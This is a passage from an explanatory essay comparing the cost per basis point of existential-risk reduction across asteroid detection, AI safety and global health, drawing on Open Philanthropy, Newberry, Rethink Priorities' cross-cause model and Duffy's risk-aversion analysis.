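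Open Philanthropy reported the later, much larger increase when it explained why it had cut its yearly funding for GiveWell's recommendations. At just over 2,000x, each dollar has to raise the incomes of four people by about 1% for a year, or a charity has to save a year of healthy life for about $50. On the 2021 curve, if nothing else had changed, total funding for those charities would have to fall by about three-quarters to move the bar from 1,150x to 2,000x.

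Open Philanthropy warned in 2021 that neither its bar nor the estimates it compares with the bar were reliably within a factor of two of the truth. But it could test the bar against the size of the problem. About 5 million children under five die each year, and at GiveWell's cost per life saved, preventing all those deaths would cost $20 billion to $35 billion a year, less than the world spends on health aid. A way to spend more than $3 billion a year ten times as effectively as that would have to do as much good as ending child mortality, which leaves limited room for the true bar to be far above 1,000x. NunoSempere's budget floor relies on similar reasoning, because money can't remove more risk than exists.

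In the same units, $20 billion per basis point is $25,000 a life for people now alive, or $625 per healthy year if they have 40 years left on average. That scored 80x when Cotra gave the interview, slightly worse than cash transfers, and 160x once Open Philanthropy doubled the value it placed on a healthy year. Both are far below 1,000x. Counting only people now alive, a basis point would have to cost $3.2 billion or less to meet the 2021 global health bar, and $1.6 billion or less to meet the later one.

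Open Philanthropy explicitly leaves the far future out of its global health framework and divides its money between worldviews instead of scoring them all in one unit, so these conversions are not its longtermist bar.

### What remains unpublished

Karnofsky said he couldn't give much public detail about the longtermist bar because it was defined by reference to particular grants. "Tier 4" meant as good value as the weakest grants in tier 4, and only the people who used the guidance knew which grants those were. He gave no price per basis point that could replace Cotra's.

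Several readers asked him to publish the ranked list, pointing out that global health funders are open about what falls below their bar. Staff at Rethink Priorities and at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, said they would be happy for their own tiers to be public. Others objected that asking every grantee for permission would take time and might damage relationships, since Open Philanthropy had made about 142 grants in the period. One reader suspected that a tier could easily be off by one, because the team had worked quickly and probably concentrated on grants near the new bar. Another volunteered their own project, then withdrew the offer because they expected people to misread the tiers.

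Cotra's description of the foundation suggests another reason why only the global health side has a numerical bar. She said the global health staff used quantitative estimates far more than the longtermist staff did. The global health staff could choose from hundreds of causes and calculate how many lives each dollar would improve. The longtermist staff had picked problems that only about ten people were working on, and they spent most of their effort persuading capable people to work on them.

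The Long-Term Future Fund's bar is even harder to express in basis points. Habryka's $1 billion and the similar prices another of its grantmakers gave Zhang were personal guesses about what the whole movement should pay, and neither offered them as a rule for the fund's own grants. A fund that depends on each year's donations also can't use the last-dollar method as an endowment does, because it has little money to carry forward. In the example above, a fund that received and spent $100 million a year would accept a project at $25 million per basis point in year 1 and refuse one at $16.7 million in year 2. Its bar could therefore change a lot from year to year even if its judgement of projects stayed the same.

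## Asteroid detection as a yardstick

A grantmaker can rank projects, as Open Philanthropy did, without calculating what it costs to reduce risk by one basis point. Writers on existential risk often use asteroid surveys as a reference because anyone can calculate that cost for them from public figures. On the most detailed set of inputs, the surveys so far have cost about $180 trillion per basis point of extinction risk reduced.

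### A measurable risk

Open Philanthropy's *asteroid detection* (2013) called asteroid risk "extremely quantifiable" compared with other global catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war. Scientists infer from past impacts how often large objects hit the Earth, and their estimates agree to within about a factor of two. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* assumes that an object big enough that it might end humanity, at least 10 km across, hits every 100 million years. Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021) uses a rate of one every 150 million years, and an article in Big Think gives one every 200 million. By contrast, the forecasts of AI catastrophe that Hassan considered run from 0.38% to 25%, a 66-fold range.

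Since the mid-1990s, an international effort called Spaceguard has tracked near-Earth objects, mostly asteroids. In a report for the Global Priorities Institute, Newberry puts its total cost at about $600 million.

Finally, a survey measurably changes the estimated risk. Spaceguard has found more than 98% of asteroids at least 10 km across, according to Big Think, and the estimated chance that one will hit the Earth in a given year has fallen from 1 in 200 million to less than 1 in 15 billion.

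### What a survey buys

That fall is a change in what astronomers know. An asteroid is either on a collision course or it isn't, and looking at it through a telescope doesn't move it. Almost certainly, no large asteroid was due to hit the Earth this century, in which case the survey has reassured people but saved nobody. If one was, the survey would have given warning, and the warning would have helped only if people then deflected the asteroid or stored enough food to survive the aftermath. A survey's effect is therefore

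**risk averted = chance that an object is on course × chance that its impact would cause extinction × chance that a warning prevents this**

Crediting an asteroid survey with the whole fall in the estimated risk leaves out the chance that a warning would lead to a rescue. If one warning in twenty would do so, the survey looks twenty times as effective as it is.

### Newberry's calculation

Newberry makes two versions of the estimate because scientists agree that an object 1 to 10 km across would devastate the world, but they do not agree that a larger one would end humanity. He treats the version based on the first claim as a robust lower bound on cost-effectiveness and the version based on the second as a tentative upper bound.

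| | Catastrophic assumption | Existential assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Size of object | 1 to 10 km | 10 km or more |
| Cost of the survey | $600 million | $600 million |
| Chance of impact in a century, before the survey | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Loss if it hits | 1.9 billion deaths | 1% chance of losing 10^14 future lives |
| Chance that a warning averts the loss | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Expected lives saved | 19,000 | 33,000 |
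| Cost per life | $31,600 | $18,000 |

The impact rates are the best-supported inputs. A 1992 NASA report said that such an impact could kill a quarter of the world's population, and Newberry applies that to an average population of 7.5 billion to get 1.9 billion deaths. He assumes "at least" a 1% chance that a larger object would cause extinction. The 1 in 20 is a placeholder. He says that there is little evidence for any precise figure, since nobody has ever averted an impact, and that discussing deflection in detail could spread dangerous information.

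Multiplying 1 in 1.5 million by 1% and then by 5% gives a reduction in existential risk of 1 in 3 billion. A basis point is 300,000 times as large, so at $600 million for that reduction, it would cost $180 trillion. That is nearly two years of world output and about 56,000 times the $3.2 billion at which NunoSempere would refuse a project.

The price of $18,000 per life looks far more reasonable, but only because the calculation includes 10^14 future people. With only the 8 billion people now alive, the price is $225 million per life. With the 75 billion people that Thorstad's simple model gives at a one-in-six risk per century, it is $24 million. Newberry calculates that each dollar saves about 500 million future lives if humanity settles the Solar System. The price per basis point is the same in every case.

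Lowering the chance of extinction, by contrast, raises the price in proportion. A forum post, *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, estimates a 0.05% chance of never fully recovering from a repeat of the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Using that instead of Newberry's 1% raises the price to about $3,500 trillion per basis point. Even if every impact of this size would kill everyone and every warning would prevent it, the survey would still have cost $90 billion per basis point, because such impacts are so rare.

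The catastrophic result is a better argument for the survey. The cost is $31,600 per life, about nine times the $3,500 that Newberry gives for the best traditional charities but far below the roughly $9 million that governments commonly assign to a statistical life. It is also close to the $25,000 per present life implied by Cotra's estimate for pandemic defences.

### $71 million or $600 million

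In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use asteroid detection as a relatively robust example of improving the far future. They adopt Newberry's 1% and 5% but use a cost of $71 million, the survey's total up to 2012, which gives $21 trillion per basis point. By then the survey had found over 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across and, across 99% of the sky, all of those at least 10 km across.

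They compare each option with handing out bed nets against malaria, which saves 0.025 lives per $100. This table shows the lives saved per $100 by asteroid detection, for three estimates of how many people will live in the future. The middle column repeats their calculation using Newberry's cost.

| Expected future people | Survey at $71 million | Survey at $600 million | Finding the remaining asteroids |
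|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (their main estimate) | 500 million | 56 million | 300,000 |
| 10^18 (low) | 500 | 56 | 0.3 |
| 10^14 (restricted) | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.00003 |

On the restricted estimate, the survey is twice as cost-effective as bed nets at the lower cost and a quarter as cost-effective at the higher one. The lower cost seems fairer for judging extinction risk, since most of the later money was presumably spent on smaller objects. But Newberry warns that an almost identical figure, $70 million, may leave out some of the costs.

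Greaves and MacAskill's main and low estimates favour asteroid work by a wide margin because they include some chance of a far larger future. The low estimate requires only a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the Solar System. They say asteroid defence is among the easier ways of reducing extinction risk to quantify, but not the most significant, and go on to discuss pandemics and AI. In their pandemic example, spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would cut a 1-in-22,000 risk by 1%. That comes to $55 trillion per basis point, between the two costs for the asteroid survey.

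### The asteroids still to find

Finishing the search should be much worse value than starting it. Newberry estimates a 1 in 150 million chance that an object at least 10 km across will hit Earth this century, a hundredth of the estimate before the survey. He assumes that finding the last few such objects would cost $1.2 billion, twice as much as the whole programme so far. At those figures, saving a life should cost $3.6 million, 200 times as much as before.

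Newberry instead reports just under $1,800 per life, a tenth of the figure for the original survey. The calculation leaves out the 1% chance of extinction and the 1-in-20 chance of a rescue, which together would multiply the cost by 2,000. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper includes both and gives a 1-in-300-billion cut in extinction risk for the $1.2 billion, which works out to $36,000 trillion per basis point.

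Newberry's estimate for smaller objects also leaves out the chance of a rescue. He multiplies a remaining risk of 1 in 120,000 by 1.9 billion deaths, assumes that further work could reduce the expected toll of 16,000 to near zero, and gets $75,000 per life. But finding the last asteroids would only show whether any were on course to hit Earth. It would not stop them. Assuming the same 1-in-20 chance of a rescue, the cost is $1.5 million per life. Comets pose a similar risk, and Newberry expects them to cost much more to track, because they spend little time near the Sun and are very hard to detect elsewhere.

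NASA's next survey instrument is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope. Behind the Black's *NASA approves $1.2 billion asteroid-hunting space telescope* reports that the agency committed $1.2 billion to it, roughly double an earlier estimate of $500 million to $600 million, and planned to launch it by 2028. The total matches the figure Newberry extrapolated from past spending. Space Odyssey Hub's *NEO Surveyor* reports that SpaceX won the launch contract in February 2025, at about $100 million including related costs. A budget request for 2024 had cut the telescope's funding by about 75%, and Congress later restored it.

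NASA's budget is uncertain again. In 2026, GAO, the US government's audit office, found that 25 of 36 NASA projects had reported effects from staff cuts. The president's budget request for 2027 would cut the agency's funding by more than 20%. A further delay to the telescope would barely affect extinction risk, since its main targets are asteroids of 140 metres and up. If it also found every remaining asteroid of 10 km or more, and all its cost counted towards preventing extinction, a basis point of risk reduction would cost the same $36,000 trillion.

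### Paying for deflection as well

Newberry built on an earlier estimate from *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007), which considered a hypothetical plan to detect all near-Earth asteroids over the next century and deflect any on course for the Earth. Matheny's estimate therefore includes the costs and benefits of deflection, whereas Newberry counts only the cost of the search. Matheny assumed that the defence would work half the time, ten times Newberry's placeholder rate.

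AI Impacts combined Matheny's 50% with a US estimate of $250 million a year for tracking asteroids and testing a deflection. It assumed that any impact by an object at least 10 km across would end humanity. The programme would reduce extinction risk from 2015 to 2100 by 0.0043 basis points. AI Impacts scaled this up to $58.1 billion a year for one basis point, or $5 trillion over the 86 years.

AI Impacts raises its estimated price by assuming that the spending continues indefinitely, although its source expected to need that much for less than ten years. It also applies the long-run impact rate to years after Spaceguard had found nearly all the largest asteroids, which lowers the estimate. With the remaining risk of 1 in 150 million per century, the price would be 150 times higher, about $750 trillion.

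| Estimate | Cost | Extinction if the object hits | Warning or defence works | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2015–2100 | $21.5 billion | 100% | 50% | $5 trillion |
| Newberry, remaining asteroids, as published | $1.2 billion | 100% | 100% | $18 trillion |
| Greaves and MacAskill, survey to 2012 | $71 million | 1% | 5% | $21 trillion |
| Newberry, whole survey | $600 million | 1% | 5% | $180 trillion |
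| Remaining asteroids, with both factors | $1.2 billion | 1% | 5% | $36,000 trillion |

The prices differ 7,200-fold, even though everyone roughly agrees on how often large objects hit the Earth.

### Barrett on the value of knowing more

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, asks how much it is worth paying for research before choosing between precautions. GCR stands for global catastrophic risk, the risk of events that could seriously damage or destroy civilisation, whether or not they kill everyone. Barrett compares two precautions in a deliberately simple model:

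- Tracking and redirecting asteroids would cost $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion.
- Storing a year's food for 7 billion people, at 70 cents a day each, would cost about $1.8 trillion. It would also help after a nuclear war, or after an impact by one of the dark comets that telescopes tend to miss.

He measures each by how much it lowers the yearly probability of a global catastrophe per dollar, which avoids putting a value on civilisation. He notes that published estimates of that value run from $10 billion to infinity. Boslough (2016) sees the same difficulty in the usual case for planetary defence, which relies on a method engineers developed to assess failures in aircraft and nuclear plants. That method starts to break down for human extinction, because one could argue that the value of the human race is infinite.

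The most a funder should pay for perfect information is

**cost of the option it would have chosen × (risk removed by the best option ÷ risk removed by the chosen one) − cost of the best option**

Suppose a funder plans to buy a $10 billion programme, and research shows that a different $10 billion programme would remove 50% more risk. The funder could pay up to $5 billion for that research without getting less risk reduction per dollar. Barrett ran 10,000 simulations, with these results.

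| Risks included | Fall in yearly risk per dollar: tracking | Fall in yearly risk per dollar: food | Better option | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 4 × 10^-17 | 2 × 10^-18 | Tracking, in 99.9% of cases | $400 million |
| The same, plus nuclear war | 4 × 10^-17 | 1 × 10^-16 | Food, in 80% of cases | $2 billion |

With nuclear war left out, research would change the choice in only one case in a thousand. If all the value comes from those cases, each change must be worth about $400 billion. It can be worth that much only because the food stockpile costs $1.8 trillion and Barrett ignores budget limits. A foundation that could never afford the stockpile would gain nothing by learning that it was better value for money.

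Barrett's tracking programme reduces the risk of global catastrophe by about 0.09 basis points over 30 years, at roughly $83 billion per basis point. He counts impacts by objects as small as 1 km across, so this is the cost of reducing catastrophic risk rather than extinction risk. If one in a hundred of these catastrophes ended humanity, reducing extinction risk by one basis point would cost about $8.3 trillion.

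### How much money asteroids could absorb

In the 2021 forum thread, Zhang illustrated what a good small grant might look like with a hypothetical $100,000 project that would remove a tenth of Ord's one-in-a-million asteroid risk. He specified that someone outside the movement could run it with little oversight and that its own risks were negligible. That reduction is 0.001 basis points, so the project costs $100 million per basis point, which Zhang called "a pretty good deal".

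The price depends on Ord's figure, which is 150 times the remaining chance that an asteroid at least 10 km across will hit the Earth this century. Ord's figure presumably also covers comets, smaller objects and errors in the models. If the remaining large asteroids were the only danger and 1% of their impacts caused extinction, the same $100,000 project would work out at $1.5 trillion per basis point.

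Asteroid detection can remove so little risk that, even at $100 million per basis point, Ord's figure supports spending at most $1 million on it. The limit is much lower if the remaining large asteroids are the only danger.

| Remaining risk | Basis points | Most worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's one in a million | 0.01 | $1 million |
| 1 in 150 million, if every impact causes extinction | 0.00007 | $6,700 |
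| 1 in 150 million, if 1% of impacts do | 0.0000007 | $67 |

Ten projects like Zhang's would use up the amount in the first row. A funder with $1 billion could put only $1 million into asteroids before having to look elsewhere. Asteroids can therefore help set a price for risk reduction, but they can't be a fallback for funders the way cash transfers are in global health.

### What carries over to AI

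The same multiplication applies to AI estimates, and leaving out a factor distorts them as much as it distorted Newberry's figure for the remaining asteroids.

The closest AI counterpart to an asteroid survey is a test for dangerous capabilities in a new system. The test is useful only if it might find a danger and the developer would act on the result rather than release the system anyway, just as an asteroid survey is useful only if people could deflect an asteroid or store food.

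The asteroid survey also sets a minimum standard for AI programmes. At the survey's cost of $21 trillion per basis point, a $1 billion AI programme would match it by removing 0.005 microdooms. A programme that couldn't do that would be hard to defend as a way of preventing extinction. Meeting the standard proves very little, however, because Hassan's original inputs, with the mistaken 0.75% risk, exceed it by a factor of more than 7,000.

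Government spending on asteroid defence doesn't show what anybody would pay to prevent extinction, so spending $600 million on a 1-in-1.5-million danger doesn't imply that governments should spend vastly more on AI. Marks (2022) points out that planetary defence policy has concentrated on objects the size of the one that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia, which could destroy a city or a region, because those are the most likely to reach Earth. AI Impacts similarly notes that an ideal version of its own analysis would count only the part of the cost that went towards preventing extinction. If 1% of Spaceguard's $600 million was for preventing extinction, the survey's cost falls from $180 trillion to $1.8 trillion per basis point.

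The asteroid figures rest on evidence that has no equivalent in AI, where there is no record of past catastrophes from which to infer a rate. Astronomers can estimate how many large asteroids exist, and so what share they have found, but AI companies keep building new systems, so there is no fixed number of them to assess. Deflecting an asteroid is also plausible. Advocates told Open Philanthropy that several methods could use components of existing technology, though AI Impacts notes that the largest objects may be beyond current means. AI researchers have no comparable design for making a very capable system safe. Safety research may also increase risk by speeding up AI development, whereas searching for asteroids doesn't make an impact more likely.

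Returns to further spending also differ between asteroid detection and AI safety. Because the first survey found nearly all the large asteroids, the price of a basis point rises about 1,700-fold, from Greaves and MacAskill's $21 trillion to the $36,000 trillion for the remainder. On the logarithmic curve for AI safety, growth from 350 to 2,000 people raises the price less than sixfold. AI Impacts suspected that its prices overstate the cost of reducing AI risk a little further, because they cover complete programmes, including the expensive last part, and AI safety had received little money. It also noted that society might be able to remove some AI risk at no cost, for instance through an agreement not to race.

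## Models that compare AI risk with other causes

Asteroid surveys are a useful comparison for donors who have already decided to work on existential risk, but donors choosing between AI safety, malaria nets and better conditions for farmed hens need estimates for all three in the same unit. In 2023, Rethink Priorities released a tool for this, the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which expresses the effect of every project in healthy years of human life (DALYs) per extra $1,000.

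### How the model simulates a project

Users enter ranges instead of single numbers. For a hen welfare campaign, the ranges cover the number of hens, the share the campaign would reach, how much their lives would improve, and how much a hen's welfare counts relative to a human's. For a project on existential risk, they include the chance that the project works, the size of its effect, and the yearly risk of extinction in several future periods. The program draws a value from every range, calculates a result, and repeats this 150,000 times.

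The model also randomly determines whether the project works in each run. If a project has a 30% chance of failing, it has no effect in 30% of the runs. Cutting every result by 30% would be simpler and give the same average, but it wouldn't show users how likely their money is to achieve nothing.

A run of an existential risk project can end in four ways:

- No catastrophe was coming, so the project gains nothing.
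- The catastrophe happens despite the project, which again gains nothing.
- The project prevents an extinction and gets credit for all the human life that follows.
- The project backfires and causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened.

Rethink Priorities assumes that a project changes the risk for a few decades and has no permanent effect on it. Nearly all the value of preventing extinction therefore depends on what happens afterwards. By default, the model stops counting after 1,000 years and assumes no more people than the Earth can support. If the user extends the period, humans eventually spread to other stars at the same constant speed in every direction, so the settled region is a growing sphere. With D habitable stars per unit of volume, P people per star, speed s and T years of expansion before extinction, this implies

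**years of life = (π/3) × D × P × s³ × T⁴**

Doubling the number of people per star doubles the total. Doubling the speed of expansion multiplies it by 8, and doubling the time until extinction multiplies it by 16. This is why Rethink Priorities found that these two inputs mattered more than any other the user could enter.

With a long future, existential risk projects had by far the highest expected value on inputs that Rethink Priorities found plausible. But 150,000 runs were too few to estimate it reliably, and the average switched between positive and negative each time they ran the model. Under the default inputs, a small AI project has a 2.5% chance of helping and cuts extinction risk by 55 microdooms when it does. It therefore prevents an extinction in about 1.4 runs per million, so four out of five sets of 150,000 runs would contain no prevented extinctions, while a billion runs would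 contain about 1,400.

### The default AI projects

Rethink Priorities' overview of the model doesn't list the default inputs, but users have reported several. Mo Putera listed the defaults for the small AI project in an April 2026 comment on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*. The tool also includes an AI "megaproject" costing $8 billion to $20 billion.

| | Small AI project | AI megaproject |
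|---|---|---|
| No effect | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Reduces risk | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Increases risk | 1.1% | 0.8% |

The last two rows come from splitting the chance of any effect 70 to 30. Oddly, the larger project is less likely to have an effect. A reader pointed this out in the forum discussion of Shiller's *Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, and a member of the team agreed that it should probably be the other way round.

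Another reader thought $8 billion ought to buy much better odds. The team replied that the technical problems might be too hard to solve with any amount of money, or easy enough that people would solve them without the project. Even if the problems were somewhere in between, someone would still have to persuade companies and governments to adopt the solutions.

NunoSempere mistakenly put the megaproject's cost at $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, when it should have been $133 million to $333 million. The error probably came from rounding the project's 0.6% cut in risk to 0.5% and then dropping the percent sign.

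The 0.6% is also doubtful. It comes from a commenter on Shiller's post, who started from a 3% chance of success and applied "a bunch of multipliers". If it is an absolute cut in expected risk, and the project has a 1.9% chance of helping, each success would have to remove about 32 percentage points of risk. Most estimates of AI risk are lower than that, and Rethink Priorities considered it implausible that even a billion-dollar project would remove a significant portion of any one threat.

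The 0.6% is more likely a relative cut, since the model measures effects as a proportional fall in yearly risk. At a starting risk of 25%, a 0.6% relative cut is 15 basis points, at $530 million to $1.3 billion each. At 5%, it is three basis points, at $2.7 billion to $6.7 billion each. The project therefore probably costs more than $133 million to $333 million per basis point.

These figures are not forecasts by Rethink Priorities. The team had hoped to supply defaults that reflected the best evidence but couldn't agree on them, and it told users to put "very little trust" in the ones it supplied. One reader noticed that a project on natural disasters scored about as well as the two AI projects. The team explained that, over 1,000 years, much of the value of preventing natural disasters comes from fairly small ones that would kill many people without ending humanity.

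### What the chance of harm does to the result

The expected effect of a project that might backfire is

**chance of any effect × (chance it helps × size of the cut − chance it harms × size of the increase)**

The sign of the result depends only on the part in brackets. Raising the chance of no effect from 96.4% to 99% shrinks the expected effect without changing its sign. This table gives the value in brackets, with the reduction from a successful project set to 1.

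| Chance that an effect is good | Harm is 30% as large as the benefit | Harm is as large | Harm is three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 55% | 0.42 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

Putera reported that a harmful outcome in the model raises the probability of extinction by 30%, which could mean two things. If the harm is 30% as large as the benefit, it reduces the project's expected value by only 13%. If the whole extinction risk rises by 30%, a success has to cut that risk by at least 13% to offset the expected harm. A success by the small project would cut it by far less. At an AI risk of 1%, a 30% rise is 3,000 microdooms, so a 1.1% chance of it adds about 32 microdooms in expectation. A 2.5% chance of averting 55 microdooms averts only 1.4 in expectation.

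The smaller harm is more likely the intended one, because another Rethink Priorities model defines harm as a fraction of the benefit, and because the larger harm would make the small project more than 20 times as harmful as it is helpful. But users who take the 30% literally would reach the opposite conclusion about whether to fund the project.

Rethink Priorities also warned that the model draws each input independently. Suppose that one future in ten is 1,000 times as valuable as the others, and that a project would do as much harm if it backfired as good if it succeeded. If the chance of harm is 30% in every kind of future, the project's expected value is positive. If the chance is 75% in the valuable futures and 25% in the others, the average is still 30%, but the expected value becomes negative, with a slightly larger magnitude. For example, a safety project that speeds up AI might be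 most likely to backfire in the worlds where AI would later make space settlement easy.

### Disagreement about the sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, wrote in a comment on Hassan's post that all the difficulty lies in "having the sign of your impact be positive". He thought a neutral effect was very unlikely, because even worthless research distracts people, and exaggerated results encourage false hope.

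Yudkowsky's comment therefore challenges the model's most common outcome, the 96.4% of runs in which a small project does nothing. Under the mild version of the harm branch, the expected value would fall to zero if each of those projects instead did harm equal to 2.3% of the benefit of a success. A project would then not be worth funding even if its chance of success were exactly as reported.

MichaelDickens thinks much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, and added that research on today's models may crowd out more important long-term work. He advised against starting a career in the field without a theory of why earlier work did harm and how to avoid repeating it, and considered that theory more important than adjusting a model's inputs. Putera similarly concluded from the Rethink Priorities defaults that anyone averse to risk should first try to settle whether the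 work does more good than harm.

NunoSempere disagrees about technical research. He thinks it probably doesn't raise existential risk, although he is unsure how much good it does. His view would move a technical project towards the top row of the table. If the possible harm is as large as the benefit, raising the chance of a good effect from 70% to 95% raises the expected value from 0.40 to 0.90 times the benefit.

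These views conflict less than they seem to, because "safety research" covers very different kinds of work. A training method that makes a chatbot more obedient also makes it a better product, so Dickens's objection applies directly. It applies less to a study of how a deployed model could deceive its users. A donor can ask whether an AI company would fund a given project anyway, which is easier to answer than whether the whole field has done more good than harm.

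### AI projects beside bed nets and hens

In a separate comparison published in 2023, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities tested what she called the common-sense case for reducing existential risk, counting only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years and assuming that population and quality of life stay close to today's. She compared twelve hypothetical versions of a $100 million project, with different chances of helping and harming, to other causes.

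| Use of the money | Cost per basis point | Healthy years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns against caged hens, at Rethink Priorities' welfare estimates | | 1,132 |
| Project 7 (90% chance of an effect, 90% of effects good) | $139 million | 844 |
| Project 4 (same chances, smaller cut) | $625 million | 188 |
| Campaigns against caged hens, at low welfare estimates | | 73 |
| Malaria nets | | 19 |
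| Project 1 (20% chance of an effect, 55% of effects good) | $5 billion | 13 |

The two rows for hens differ 15-fold because Duffy used two estimates of how much a hen can suffer or enjoy life compared with a human. The first averages 0.29, assuming hens are conscious, and the second ranges from 0.01 to 0.04.

In Duffy's results, reducing existential risk by one basis point is worth roughly 130 million healthy years. About 8 billion people living for 150 years gives 1.2 trillion years, and a ten-thousandth of that is 120 million. The other 10 million or so presumably come from smaller catastrophes, which Duffy also counted. Malaria nets cost about $52 per healthy year in her model, so an existential risk project is better value than nets if it costs less than about $7 billion per basis point, and at least ten times better if it costs less than roughly $700 million.

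Duffy's most optimistic plausible project costs $139 million per basis point. The logarithmic model gives half that, $69 million, for a field of 2,000 people. NunoSempere's research benchmark is $7.4 million, about half the cost of Project 10, which Duffy called implausible because it removes more risk per dollar than researchers in the field usually claim is possible. A donor who believes the benchmark would choose AI safety over hen welfare even at the high welfare estimates, while one who accepts only what Duffy found plausible would choose hen welfare.

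In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill give a more cautious figure for AI. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. At those minimums, $1 billion removes a tenth of a basis point, so a full basis point costs $10 billion. They describe both assumptions as conservative, and say their argument needs only a non-negligible chance that some action has a lasting effect on the far future, not these exact numbers.

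At $10 billion per basis point, AI spending is slightly less cost-effective than malaria nets if we use Duffy's count of people in the next few generations. But on the restricted estimate of 10^14 future people, it saves 100 lives per $100, which is 4,000 times the 0.025 lives that Greaves and MacAskill estimate for nets. The cost per basis point is the same in both comparisons, and only the number of people counted differs.

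### Counting only people alive today

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis estimated the value of reducing extinction risk, counting only people already alive. He assumed that 7.6 billion people have an average of 32.5 years left to live, or 247 billion years in total. He also assumed that spending $1 billion a year would cut extinction risk this century from 1% to 0.99%. The size of that reduction comes from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity paper, but the risk in his estimate isn't specific to pandemics.

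He estimated that $1 billion would save about 330,000 years of life, which works out to about $3,000 per year of life saved. His simulation gave a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life, with a mean of $9,200. The mean is inflated in the same way as in NunoSempere's benchmark, so the $3,000 figure is a better guide for a funder with a fixed budget.

Lewis concluded that the work was good value by the standards of healthcare in rich countries but worse value than the best global health charities. This result depends heavily on his price of $100 billion per basis point. At $69 million per basis point, saving a year of life costs about $2.80. Counting only people alive today, and using Duffy's figure for malaria nets, the work breaks even with nets at about $1.3 billion per basis point. This is lower than the earlier $3.2 billion partly because the average person alive has fewer years left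 than a child saved from malaria.

A commenter on Lewis's post had helped build an earlier model, which assumed that 10,000 researchers working for ten years would lower the risk from 7% to 6%. At £50,000 per researcher per year, this would cost £5 billion, or £50 million per basis point, and save a healthy year for about £2. The commenter thought the cost should have been 10 to 100 times higher, which would still be far below Lewis's estimate.

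Another objection was that preventing human extinction could be harmful overall if farmed and wild animals mostly have bad lives and extinction would spare many of them. Lewis replied that humans may reduce the number of wild animals by taking over their habitat, so on the same view, another 100 million years of wildlife without humans would look bad too. Duffy avoided the question by giving animals no value when estimating the benefits of preventing extinction.

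### Risk aversion

A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has the same expected value as saving ten for certain, but many donors don't consider the two equally good. In a Twitter poll that Duffy used to calibrate one of her settings, about a third of the risk-averse respondents would take the gamble only if the chance of saving 1,000 people was above 5%.

Duffy modelled several kinds of aversion. Some donors want to avoid spending money that makes no difference or does harm. Others accept that a project may fail, but dislike raising the probability of a catastrophe, even if none happens. A third group cares most about avoiding the worst states of the world, whoever causes them. The table gives the adjusted value per $1,000, rounded from Duffy's logarithmic scores. A negative number means the donor should prefer to do nothing.

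| Use of the money | No risk aversion | Averse to wasting money or doing harm | Strongly averse to raising the risk | Averse to the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 7 (81% chance of helping, 9% of harming) | 844 | 100 | 630 | 130 |
| Project 9 (11% chance of helping, 9% of harming) | 806 | −500 | −400 | 130 |
| Hens, at Rethink Priorities' estimates | 1,132 | 630 | 630 | 1,300 |
| Malaria nets | 19 | 16 | 16 | 20 |

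Projects 7 and 9 have similar expected risk reductions, at 7.2 and 6.9 basis points per billion dollars, and the same chance of doing harm. But Project 9 seldom succeeds and removes about ten times as much risk when it does. Duffy scales the harm to the size of the success, so Project 9's potential harm is larger too. A donor who weighted harm about three times as heavily as benefit would be indifferent to funding Project 9. For Project 7, the weight would have to be about 30.

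Project 7's result depends on which of two methods Duffy used for donors who dislike wasting money or doing harm. The method not shown in the table gave it a slightly negative score, around −16. Project 4, which has the same chances but a smaller cut in risk, scored positive under both.

Duffy's assumptions also favour work on existential risk. Every project has a positive expected effect, and a backfire never does more harm than a success does good. If the harm were three times the benefit, a project like Project 9 would be worse than nothing even for a risk-neutral donor.

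### How the length of the future reorders the causes

In the original model, choosing a longer future favours existential risk projects because it raises the value of survival but not of bed nets or hen welfare work. A reader of Shiller's post called this lopsided. If saving children affects economic growth, and growth affects extinction risk, then nets also have far-future effects that the model leaves out. Another commenter was willing to ignore those effects, expecting most of them to be negligible without a specific mechanism linking them to extinction.

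Others thought the defaults counted far too little of the future. One argued that surviving this century could be worth the equivalent of 10^70 happy lives, and that the model would undervalue work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10^20. The team replied that users could set a faster expansion or more people per star, but they didn't think the objection affected the model's main purpose. Once the future is large, existential risk work has an enormous expected value, and a donor's choice depends on how they feel about a small chance of success, which an even larger future doesn't change.

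Rethink Priorities built a newer model for its Cross-Cause Fund, which it launched in May 2026 to divide donations among existing funds. The model scores every fund in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years ahead, and under eight attitudes to risk. It then combines 14 "worldviews", each with weights for the periods, an attitude to risk and an assumption about how much animals matter.

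Because the model assumes a time of perils, most of the expected benefit of preventing extinction comes after 500 years. Any weight meaningfully above zero on that period gives funds working on global catastrophic risks very large scores. Five of the worldviews, which together hold 30% of the credence, give no weight to anything after 100 years, which prevents the period after 500 years from determining the whole allocation.

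A longer future doesn't always favour these funds, either. Laura Duffy, who answered questions about the model, explained that someone with a highly risk-averse worldview and a 1% weight on the last period might avoid some of them. A longer future increases the loss from a permanent mistake as well as the value of success, which can count against a fund with a high enough chance of raising existential risk.

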